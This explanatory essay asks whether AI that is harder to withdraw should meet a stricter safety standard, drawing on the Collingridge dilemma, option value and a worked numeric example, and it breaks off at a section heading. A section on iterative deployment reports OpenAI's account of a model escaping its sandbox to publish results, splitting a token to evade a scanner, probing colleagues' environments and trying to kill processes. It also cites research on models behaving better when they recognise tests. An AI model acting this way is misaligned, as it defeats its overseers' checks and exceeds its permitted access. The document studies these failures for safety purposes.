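# Should AI that is harder to withdraw have to meet a higher safety standard?

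## What it means for AI to be embedded, and what withdrawing it involves

AI systems differ in how hard they are to withdraw once people rely on them. Some run alongside an older way of working that staff could quickly resume. Organisations have rebuilt their software, staffing and routines around other systems, and would have to rebuild much of this again to remove them. One question in AI safety and technology policy is whether this difficulty should affect how safe a system must be before it is deployed.

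A hospital might try out an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a single ward where nurses still make their usual rounds and score patients by hand. A hospital group might have run the same tool on every ward for five years. In that time it has cut back the night rounds, tied its rosters and laboratory orders to the tool's risk scores, and trained its newer nurses to respond to alerts rather than look for the early signs themselves. If the tool turns out to miss many cases in patients over eighty, both can turn it off that afternoon. The ward would lose very little, but the hospital group would have too few nurses on at night, software that depends on the missing scores, and staff who have never done the job unaided.

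Hospital AI tools range from easy to hard to withdraw. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, that had overseen ten deployments of AI tools and two retirements. One of the retired tools forecast busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra physician. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its everyday staffing and no longer needed the forecast. This is the easiest kind of withdrawal, and the example is slightly flattering because the committee counts a tool as "retired" only if it worked properly until it was no longer needed. Hospitals also drop tools that disappoint them. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology chiefs dropped products that patients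 ignored or that Epic, a supplier of medical-records software, had made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and fall-detection cameras at Renown.

At the other end, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a nurse called Susan through a twelve-hour night shift in which she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. She had asked not to work that night, but all week she couldn't find anyone on the staff who could override the AI scheduling system. Susan is a fictional composite based on what real nurses told Wells and Park, so her shift illustrates deep dependence but doesn't show how common it is.

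Societal embedding is the degree to which other systems, institutions and people's routines have been rebuilt around an AI system, so that they work badly or not at all without it. Contained deployment is use by a limited group, for limited tasks, with the earlier way of working still in place. Withdrawal means taking a system out of use after deployment, either through replacement, where another AI model takes over the work, or through giving up reliance, where people go back to doing the work without any AI. In research on how hospitals abandon old practices, *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* similarly separates substitution by something newer from outright rejection. Both forms of withdrawal have a withdrawal cost, which includes money, time, interrupted services and any harm during the transition.

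### Four layers of dependence

Technical dependence comes from the software built on a model. Other programs send the model requests, rely on answers in a certain form, and use thresholds that engineers tuned to its output. To withdraw the model, engineers have to find every program that calls it, give each one a substitute (another model, older code or a person) and test the result. Finding every program can be difficult, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may not know about AI that a vendor has built into a broader product and does not market as an algorithm. There is also physical dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, points to long-lived, expensive infrastructure and supply chains, and to a dominant type of model's influence on industry standards, teaching and research priorities.

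Workflows, contracts and certification make up the organisational layer. Withdrawal at this layer means rewriting procedures, ending or renegotiating contracts and, in regulated fields, getting the changed process approved. The organisation also has to decide who will do the work once the AI is gone. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that an AI tool may move work from physicians to nurses, pharmacists or care managers without anyone acknowledging the shift. A hospital that never recorded such a shift will struggle to reverse it.

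At the human layer, doing without the system requires enough people who know how to do the work and are on duty when needed. If they have left or were never trained, the hospital must recruit and train staff before it can safely withdraw the system. *Not Replaced, but Reinvented*, an article on medical education, raises the concern that doctors who rely on AI will lose proficiency in clinical reasoning, and recommends that students practise on simulated cases without AI.

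Social dependence involves the habits, attachments and expectations of people outside the organisation. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) observes that once people have built social practices around a technology, changing it becomes expensive and difficult for users to accept. Attachment can form quickly and with little basis. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's conversation. Carr (2008) recalls in *Eliza's World* that many users became convinced it could feel empathy. Withdrawal in this layer requires giving people notice, an explanation, an acceptable alternative, and time to change their habits.

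One layer can deepen without the others. Wells and Park describe a hospital that uses an on-screen "AI nurse" to discharge patients. The hospital has come to depend on the tool, but one elderly patient has not, and he throws a shoe at the screen because he wants to talk to a human.

Where dependence does build up, it can end in lock-in, a state in which leaving costs so much that users stay even when they would not choose the system afresh. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts a formula by the economist Brian Arthur to show how this could happen with AI. The benefit U that one person gets from handing a task to AI is

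U = P(n)/C + r·n

where n is the number of people already doing so, P(n) is the rate at which the method succeeds, C is the effort it takes, and r is the gain from each additional person working the same way. The model assumes that P falls as n rises, because people who delegate everything stop catching errors, and the errors spread. Yet U keeps growing as long as r is larger than the loss in P/C that each new user brings. Individuals therefore go on joining, and have little reason to leave alone, while the quality of the work declines for everyone. Meanwhile their ability to judge the results may fade. Whether real workplaces behave like this depends on the size of r and on how steeply P falls, and the formula leaves both open.

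### Switching a system off and coping without it

The power to switch a system off depends on who holds the password, the contract or the legal right. The ability to bear the consequences depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills, procedures and equipment that can do the work without the AI. An organisation can have one without the other. Susan's colleagues could presumably have drawn up a roster by hand, but none of them had the authority to overrule the software. The hospital group with the faulty sepsis tool has the authority to switch it off but lacks a good fallback.

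An outage is an unplanned withdrawal, so it shows on a small scale what losing an AI system involves. A general practitioner quoted in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a review of interview studies, imagines the system going down and says, "then sorry, I can't diagnose", before praising pen and paper. In fertility clinics, according to *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, an outage forces staff back to manual protocols, sometimes just when they must time a drug or schedule an embryo transfer. The paper recommends a written manual fallback for every workflow that includes AI.

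Weizenbaum went much further in 1976. Once an organisation has built a computer into enough of its vital parts, he wrote, nobody can remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure", and introducing computers into some human activities may therefore be "an irreversible commitment". In a comment published alongside Carr's essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which reads just as well that way. Kelly argued that printing, writing and the alphabet all became indispensable and irreversible, and people are better off for them, so irreversibility alone is no reason to worry. That seems right, but Kelly judges printing with centuries of hindsight that someone deciding whether to commit to a new technology doesn't have.

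### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, built a theory on that predicament. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) starts from the premise that avoiding a technology's harms takes both knowledge of the harms and the ability to change the technology. Society seldom has both at once. Early on, it can still change the technology but does not know enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time those harms were obvious, roads, industries and daily life were organised around the car.

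Collingridge focused on keeping late changes affordable, and did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. He argued that technologies become entrenched because they grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many. He therefore advised decision makers to favour choices that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and inexpensive to detect, do little damage while they last, and be inexpensive to undo. Genus and Stirling list the features he treated as signs of an inflexible technology, namely long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure.

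In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy found a gap in the advice to take the most correctable path. Ease of correction costs money, as Collingridge accepted, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so the advice would have given no guidance at the stage where it was supposed to help. Croy concluded that developers should always keep some correctable options among those they pursue, but that not every option has to be correctable. He also doubted that people are often as ignorant as the dilemma assumes. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could predict its effects far better than those of the car in 1908.

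Experience since 1980 supports a weaker version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, especially when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Pollutants, for example, follow known chemistry whatever machine emits them. The article reports less success with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks closer to these cases.

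The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the electrification of Western cities, used the term "technological momentum" for the inertia that a large technology gains once it is widely used. It gains this inertia because engineers have learned its methods, factories make its parts, and banks depend on its success, as *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes counted engineering schools, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as components of an electrical system, alongside its turbines and high-voltage grids.

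Writers on AI disagree about how embedded it already is. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) warns that continuous deployment in critical infrastructure may reveal bad effects only after serious harm, but holds that deliberate regulation can still deal with the dilemma. Drawing on a survey of AI governance documents, *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) says that regulators concentrate on deployment and monitoring, when earlier design choices have already had effects that are hard to undo. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) holds that the early stage is over, sees no practical way to reverse AI's spread, and expects strict rules imposed now to fall hardest on the beneficial uses.

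### Safety maturity, readiness criteria and the question

Safety maturity is how well engineers understand the methods for predicting, testing, monitoring and correcting an AI system's behaviour, and how far experience has proven those methods. Civil aviation is the standard example of a field where such methods are mature. Its designers build in several layers of protection so that one failure does not become a disaster, its aircraft are highly standardised, and its operators track minor failures meticulously and pass on the lessons. Fatal accidents have declined over decades. Clinical AI is much less mature. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its error-reporting network to AI only in August 2026. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the error, and the fertility article points out that AI models can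 fail silently, producing confident wrong answers that clinicians then act on.

Readiness criteria are the conditions a system must meet before an organisation may deploy it in a given way. UW Health's committee has such criteria for predictive models. It evaluates a model on the health system's own patient data, has clinicians review it, and measures its alarm rate and fairness as well as its accuracy. Monitoring continues after launch, with criteria for evaluating the model again, and the committee also plans for retiring old models. But none of its five guiding principles sets a stricter test for tools that are harder to remove.

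People hold five competing positions on whether such a test belongs among the criteria. They disagree about whether AI that is harder to withdraw should have to meet a higher safety standard, and whether safety research must therefore be more mature before institutions rebuild themselves around AI.

One view is that AI should have to meet a higher safety standard the harder it is to withdraw, so AI that a whole hospital group cannot do without would face a stricter test than AI on trial in one ward. Supporters of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using the lessons from each to make the next one safer, reply that safety methods mature mainly through use. Others expect AI to spread through institutions slowly enough for regulators, courts, customers and engineers to correct problems as they arise. Some would leave the safety standard where it is and focus on keeping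 AI easy to withdraw, by maintaining fallbacks and making sure customers can switch suppliers. The most restrictive position is to hold back wide reliance on AI until alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, is far more mature than it is now.

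## The case for demanding more safety where AI is harder to withdraw

By the time staff discover that the sepsis tool misses patients over eighty, it has already failed some of them, both on the single ward and across the hospital group. The consequences are then worse for the group, which must either keep using a tool it knows is faulty or put patients at risk while it learns to work without it. If the ward and the group were equally unsure about the tool at the start, the group had more reason to wait for better evidence before adopting it.

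People who want a stricter test for AI that is hard to withdraw are generalising from cases like this. They claim only that the same chance of failure matters more to people who would have to live with the failure for longer or give up more to escape it. They need not think that embedded AI is more likely to be defective or that its benefits are small. Economists worked out much of this logic in the 1970s for decisions about forests and motorways.

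### Option value and the irreversibility effect

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners can postpone the road and still build it later, but they cannot restore a cleared forest in any useful span of time. A conventional cost-benefit analysis does not account for this asymmetry. It puts an average figure on each uncertain benefit, adds up the figures and approves the project if the total is positive. Henry showed that this method approves irreversible projects too often, even for planners who are not risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion. Under this result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, someone who expects to know more later should be more reluctant to do something now that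 they cannot reverse.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. (Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value".) Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, illustrate it with a planner who can develop a piece of land this year or next. Development brings a known benefit this year and either a benefit or a loss next year. The planner will learn which before deciding next year. A planner who has waited develops only if the news is good, and so avoids the loss. Where development looks worthwhile on average, the option value equals that loss multiplied by its probability. Fisher and Hanemann treat it as a tax to set against the benefits of committing now.

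The OECD adds that option value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A planner who will know no more next year gains nothing by waiting. Some irreversible projects will still pass when option value is counted. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which planners then weigh against the costs as usual. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that delay can do permanent harm too.

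Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They found that postponing an investment has a positive option value when a company cannot recover the money. An expected profit slightly above zero is therefore not a good enough reason for a company to make such an investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how this option value relates to the earlier concept.

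The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution, so it gives the stricter test only limited support. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) compares people who face the same uncertainty today but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. When the choice is all or nothing, expecting to learn more never makes the irreversible option more attractive. Epstein found the same for a planner who can pave farmland a little at a time. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

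In two of Epstein's other cases, the prospect of better information can push the decision either way. Someone who expects to learn more about investment returns might save more, to take advantage of the information, or less, because better-informed investing will make the savings go further. In Epstein's model, this depends on how averse to risk the saver is. Similarly, a manufacturer has to order machines before it knows the price of its product, but hires workers once it knows more. If workers can easily stand in for machines, the prospect of better information leads it to order fewer machines. If they can't, it orders more, because without the machines it could hardly expand if the price turned out to be high.

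An organisation adopting AI can resemble the manufacturer. Connecting patient records and retraining staff is expensive to undo, but this work also determines how much a hospital could gain if the AI turns out well. If the hospital expects to learn more about the AI, that could therefore be a reason to do more of this work now.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the older result. Epstein had shown that a mathematical condition is enough to produce the effect. Later economists proposed other conditions and concluded that the effect fails wherever those conditions fail. Narain and her colleagues show that this does not follow. They also argue that the effect survives in the manufacturer's case if we measure each choice by how far it is from the most flexible one available, and they regard the remaining exceptions as special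 and probably unimportant in practice. For AI, the effect seems most secure when the decision is close to all or nothing, such as whether to abolish the night rounds. When dependence grows gradually and each step changes the value of the next, it is reasonable to presume that the effect holds, though the facts of a particular case could show otherwise.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system yields 10 units of benefit per period if it is sound and loses 40 per period if it is defective. Nobody knows at first which it is, but everyone can tell after one period of use. Let p be the probability of a defect, and suppose the operator plans to use the system for two periods.

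If the operator can leave for free, a sound system yields 20 in all and a defective one loses 40, because the operator drops it after the first period. Deployment breaks even when

20(1 − p) = 40p

so p = 20/60, or 33%. If the operator cannot leave, the defective system loses 40 twice. Deployment then breaks even when

20(1 − p) = 80p

so p = 20/100, or 20%. These are the highest defect probabilities at which deployment is worth trying, so the lower figure is the stricter standard. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works with a two-period model of this kind, and his payoff expressions give the same two percentages for these numbers.

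The gap widens for systems that people mean to keep. Over T periods, the break-even probability is

p = 10T/(10T + 40) with free exit

p = 10/(10 + 40) without exit

Over ten periods, the highest acceptable chance that the system is defective is 71% if the operator can remove it and 20% if the operator can't. A limit of 71% would be reckless for a dangerous system. It is that high here because a sound system provides benefits in all ten periods, while a defective one does damage in only one before the operator removes it. An operator who can't remove the system doesn't have this protection, however long the planned period of use.

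Most real systems lie somewhere between free exit and no exit. If leaving a defective system costs c, the break-even probability becomes

p = 10T/(10T + 40 + c)

as long as leaving costs less than staying. Over two periods it falls from 33% when exit is free to 31% when exit costs 5, 25% when it costs 20, and 20% when it costs 40, at which point the operator may as well stay. This is the sliding standard that supporters of the stricter test have in mind. Each increase in withdrawal cost lowers the chance of a defect that the operator should accept.

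So far the only alternative to deployment has been never to deploy, but a real operator could also run a pilot or wait. Suppose the defect probability is 20%, the exit cost is 5 and the horizon is two periods. The first period of full deployment is worth nothing on average, because an 80% chance of gaining 10 cancels out a 20% chance of losing 40. The second period is worth 8, from an 80% chance of gaining 10. The 20% chance of incurring the exit cost reduces the total by 1, so full deployment is worth 7.

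A pilot at one tenth of the scale also averages zero in the first period. If the system is sound, the operator expands it to full scale for the second period, which is again worth 8. If it is defective, withdrawing it loses only 0.5, so the pilot is worth 7.9 on average.

The value of waiting depends on what the operator can learn without using the system. If research during the first period shows whether the system is sound, the operator deploys only a sound one and never incurs the loss from withdrawing a defective one, so waiting is worth 8. If the operator can learn this only by using the system, an operator that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first and faces the same bet, with an average return of zero.

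| Cost of leaving at full scale | Full deployment | Pilot at one tenth scale | Waiting, if research reveals the truth | Waiting, if only use does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.9 | 8 | 0 |
| Exit impossible | 0 | 7.2 | 8 | 0 |

When exit is free, deploying, piloting and waiting for research are equally good options. As exit gets harder, full deployment loses all its value, while the pilot loses only a tenth of its own. But the operator should wait only if research can substitute for use. If it can't, waiting is the worst option at an exit cost of 5, and it is no better than full deployment even when exit is impossible.

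### Whether research or use reveals the defect

When research can find the defect, the case for a stricter test is much stronger than it looks from the break-even figures, because deploying now has to be better than waiting a period, not just better than never using the system. Over two periods, deploying at once beats waiting if the probability of a defect is below 20% with free exit, or below 11% without exit. Over ten periods, the threshold stays at 20% with free exit but drops to 2.4% without it, because the operator would be risking nine more periods of losses to gain one period of benefit.

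Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when the knowledge comes from something other than the project itself. For example, biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with dependent learning, which requires some development, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells off California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development can reveal its consequences, but they think independent learning is more common in the environmental disputes they have in mind.

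Researchers still disagree about this for AI. Gans argues that laboratory work can find a system's direct effects but not those that arise as people change their behaviour in response. A social media algorithm, for example, could look harmless at first but have wider effects on behaviour once people use it. When learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, Gans finds that the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster, sometimes even when current evidence suggests that AI isn't worth adopting. When adoption is irreversible, the same chance to learn makes optimists about AI more cautious and can make pessimists more willing to try it.

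The argument for the pilot also relies on an unstated assumption that a trial at one tenth of the scale finds every defect. Suppose instead that it finds a defect with probability r, and that the operator deploys fully if the trial finds none. The pilot is then worth 7.9r and full deployment is worth 7, so the pilot is the better choice only if it catches at least 89% of defects. A trial on a ward with few patients over eighty might easily catch fewer.

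Gans makes a much harsher assumption, that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of full adoption, which makes the pilot at one-tenth scale worth only 0.79. Difficulty of exit still matters in his model, however. With a 20% chance of a defect and no exit, the best choice under his formula is to deploy at half scale in the first period. That is worth 2 on average, compared with 0 for either full deployment or never deploying.

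In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people can learn about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. A company can expand the technology but never scale it back, and it may care less than society does about the harms. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately learns, if a regulator caps how far the company may expand in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. This is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway.

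This supports expanding in steps under a limit when exit is impossible. But exit is always impossible in the model, so the proof cannot show that the limit should be tighter for AI that is harder to withdraw. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should lie. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

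### From one operator to society

A company has some reason of its own to avoid commitments it can't easily leave. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models a company choosing between deploying AI fully, running a pilot, and waiting while the technology improves. In the model, greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of pilots and waiting, but not of immediate deployment. Faster progress can also be a reason to hold off, if the system the company installs today couldn't incorporate much of the later improvement. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the know-how it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

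However, Tewari counts only the costs to the company. The calculation leaves out patients harmed by a faulty tool, and protecting them is the reason to have a safety standard.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include harm to society, and they come closest to deriving the rule that supporters of a stricter test need. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology such as generative AI. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the technology turns out to have widespread harmful uses. A sector that is using it at that point may be unable to go back. One of their examples is secondary education, where it might be impossible to remove chatbots even after it became clear that they were damaging students' learning. Their condition for letting a sector adopt the technology is, in words,

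gain from using it now > expected rate of disaster × probability of being unable to leave × loss if unable to leave

If schools and banks differed only in that schools were twice as likely to be unable to withdraw AI after adopting it, schools should wait to adopt it until the risk of disaster fell to half the level acceptable for banks. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they consider is to bar the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough to allow wider use.

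The rule is so simple partly because of how Acemoglu and Lensman set up their model. A sector that can stop using AI does so the moment disaster strikes and loses nothing, so only sectors that are stuck suffer harm. In the worked example, the operator loses 40 before anyone finds the defect, whether or not it can exit, so difficulty of exit has a smaller effect on the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the risk at the same speed however many sectors adopt AI, an assumption Gans rejects. The direction of their result seems sound, since a higher chance of getting stuck raises the expected loss, but policymakers should not rely on its size or on the exact proportion between schools and banks.

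### AI safety as control of irreversibility

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) apply the idea to the actions an AI system may take. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced system will always behave correctly, and that safety should instead mean preventing any single system from causing irreversible harm on its own authority.

They first measure how much a decision maker, human or AI, can affect. They multiply how often it makes decisions by the average impact of each decision and the number of places where the decision takes effect, and call the product "decision-energy density". They then calculate the decision maker's control by multiplying this density by the share of its decisions that take effect without others having a real chance to reverse them. In their account, whoever has the most control effectively governs the system, even if someone else is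 formally in charge.

Shu and Wei expect control to drift towards AI. Organisations send work to whatever is fast, cheap and good enough. Managers then cut staff and redesign software around it, and its advantage grows. A low error rate offers less comfort as the volume of work rises. If each of N actions has an independent probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

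1 − (1 − p)^N

If each action carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss over a million actions is 63%. Independence is doubtful, since copies of one model share the same flaws and would tend to fail together. Losses would then be less frequent than this calculation implies, but larger when they came.

Shu and Wei propose three boundaries as a remedy. AI should have no authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using force or shutting down critical infrastructure. It should have no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or large computing clusters. And it should not be able to expand its own powers faster than a small fixed rate without outside approval. They present a theorem that if these boundaries always hold, the most powerful decision maker will remain a human institution.

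Shu and Wei's theorem proves less than it appears to. In their equations, an AI system's rate of decision-making rises every period as long as it has computing power, and the boundaries do not stop this for ordinary decisions. Its control, as they define it, could therefore outgrow that of any human institution. The theorem does hold for irreversible decisions alone, but they have already set the AI's authority over those to zero, so the conclusion repeats the assumption. They also explain why real organisations gradually weaken such boundaries through steps that each look reasonable, which makes it a strong assumption that the boundaries "always hold". They name the lack of empirical calibration as the main limitation, and suggest measuring, for instance, what share of software changes AI tools initiate and how often people override them.

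The framework supports withholding certain powers from AI, which is different from requiring more evidence of safety as AI becomes harder to withdraw. An organisation could respect all three boundaries and still become unable to operate without its AI. The rostering software in Susan's hospital controls no weapons and cannot extend its own permissions, yet nobody on the staff could overrule it. Shu and Wei describe this kind of dependence well in their discussion of staff cuts and fading emergency procedures, but their boundaries would not prevent it.

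### Sorting harms by whether anyone can repair them

Another proposal, the systemic irreversibility baseline, would apply different rules to different harms. A harm crosses the baseline if nobody can get what it damaged working again, it alters trust or credibility across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central authority can contain it.

Repairable harms would stay under ordinary product-safety rules. For permanent but local harms, the maker would face strict liability, which means paying whether or not it was careless. For harms that cross the baseline, regulators would impose design limits before release, such as deliberate delays in automated decisions or human review when a model is uncertain. Job losses that result from AI working as intended would be a matter for economic policy.

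The proposal is right that fines, audits and model updates are poor protection against damage that nobody can repair, because they come after the event. People often keep relying on a false claim after hearing the correction, for example, and a fabricated accusation can damage someone's reputation for years. But limits on design have to come before release, when regulators must predict which harms a system will cause, and Collingridge thought people usually lack that knowledge at that stage. The proposal's scoring rubric may help raters agree about a harm they can describe, but it won't help them predict which harms will occur.

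The baseline also concerns permanent harm, which can come from AI that is easy to withdraw. A company can switch off a chatbot in a minute after it has permanently ruined someone's reputation. Rostering software may be nearly impossible to remove even if a manager can correct every mistake it makes. Some AI laws already use the reversibility of an outcome as a criterion, which would cover the chatbot but could miss the rostering software.

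In the worked example, the harm done before anyone finds the defect is separate from the cost of withdrawing the system, and a safety standard needs to account for both. If a defective system lost 400 per period instead of 40, the break-even probability of a defect over two periods would be 4.8% if the operator could withdraw the system freely and 2.4% if it could not. The operator would then need strong evidence of safety even for a system it could withdraw freely.

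## The case for deploying step by step and learning from use

In the worked example, an operator gains nothing by waiting if only use can reveal the defect. Supporters of iterative deployment think the same is usually true of AI. They argue that holding a system back leaves its flaws undiscovered and the people who will eventually live with it unprepared. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has based much of its approach to safety on this argument.

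In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it hoped to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, by deploying increasingly powerful systems and gaining experience of running them in the real world. It put little trust in detailed planning because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong. Releasing weaker systems first would give governments time to regulate and leave fewer situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. OpenAI also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, thought a slower take-off would be easier to make safe, and said it would change course significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

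OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues more boldly that if AI progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), extends the idea to society as a whole. He wants society to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability, and he accepts that this takes time.

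The argument has five premises: AI improves continuously, so lessons from one model carry over to the next; some failures appear only in use; society adapts to AI only through exposure to it; early mistakes are small; and people can correct those mistakes. Someone who wants a stricter test for AI that is hard to withdraw could accept the first four and reject only the last.

### Trial and error before AI

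The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means becoming good at coping with dangers once they appear. He thought governments relied too heavily on anticipation. He argued that if people had to show something was harmless before trying it, they could never try anything new, because trying things is how they find out what is harmful. They would also go on living with old hazards that the new thing might have reduced. Precautions against a predicted danger may also be useless when a different one arrives, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against both.

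Wildavsky accepted that people should prevent a danger they can predict and know how to counter. His case for trial and error also assumed that many people would run small trials independently, so that each mistake would harm only a few people and many others could learn from it. Fifty hospitals testing different sepsis tools would fit that description. If all fifty adopted the same tool in the same year, they would be running one very large trial.

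The philosopher Robert Goodin had argued that trial and error was unsuitable for nuclear power. He said it works only if errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them promptly, whereas the effects of leaking radioactive waste might not show until it was too late to change policy. Wildavsky replied in his book that people run small risks to learn how to avoid large ones, and that giving up on trials is dangerous too. That reply is fair where small trials are available, but Goodin's two conditions still apply, including to OpenAI's argument.

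### A failure that earlier tests missed

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains OpenAI's most detailed evidence that some failures appear only in use. It describes what went wrong during limited, monitored use inside the company of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

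In one incident, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model was running in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but the new one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result.

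In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to a problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the complete token. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

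OpenAI's existing evaluations had captured none of this. Many of its controls also checked only one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can add up to something no user would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new evaluations. Its models had been getting worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect, and it made the model's actions easier for users to see. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason. In another,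 it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI restored limited access, and by July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is good evidence that use can reveal failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI replayed situations it already knew about, published no catch rates, and judged for itself how serious the misses were. The new tests could miss a new kind of failure as easily as the old ones missed these.

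There is also reason to expect that tests will keep missing problems. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like bait. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave better during the test than in actual use.

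### Learning without dependence

Everything OpenAI learned from the long-running model came from contained deployment. OpenAI could pause the model easily because so little depended on it. No hospital had cut its night staff because of the model, and no outside customer lost a service. The episode therefore supports pilots and limited access at least as strongly as it supports wide release.

Defenders can answer that employees are a poor substitute for the public. Wide release brings in people who attack the system, become attached to it, or use it for purposes nobody planned. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 only after the public had used it. Gans's point that laboratories cannot observe how people will change their behaviour also applies to a small pilot.

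But a company can find failures that appear only among many users without making those users dependent on its system. For example, it could offer a diagnostic tool to a thousand hospitals and require each to keep its old procedures running. It would then see rare errors, unusual patients and attempts at misuse while every hospital could still switch the tool off. That would cost more than letting the hospitals drop their old procedures, and staff might behave differently if they knew that someone was checking the tool's work. It also could not reveal failures that come from dependence itself, such as nurses losing a skill because they no longer practise it. Learning about those from use requires some hospitals to become dependent, and it would be better to start with a few.

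### Whether progress comes in small steps

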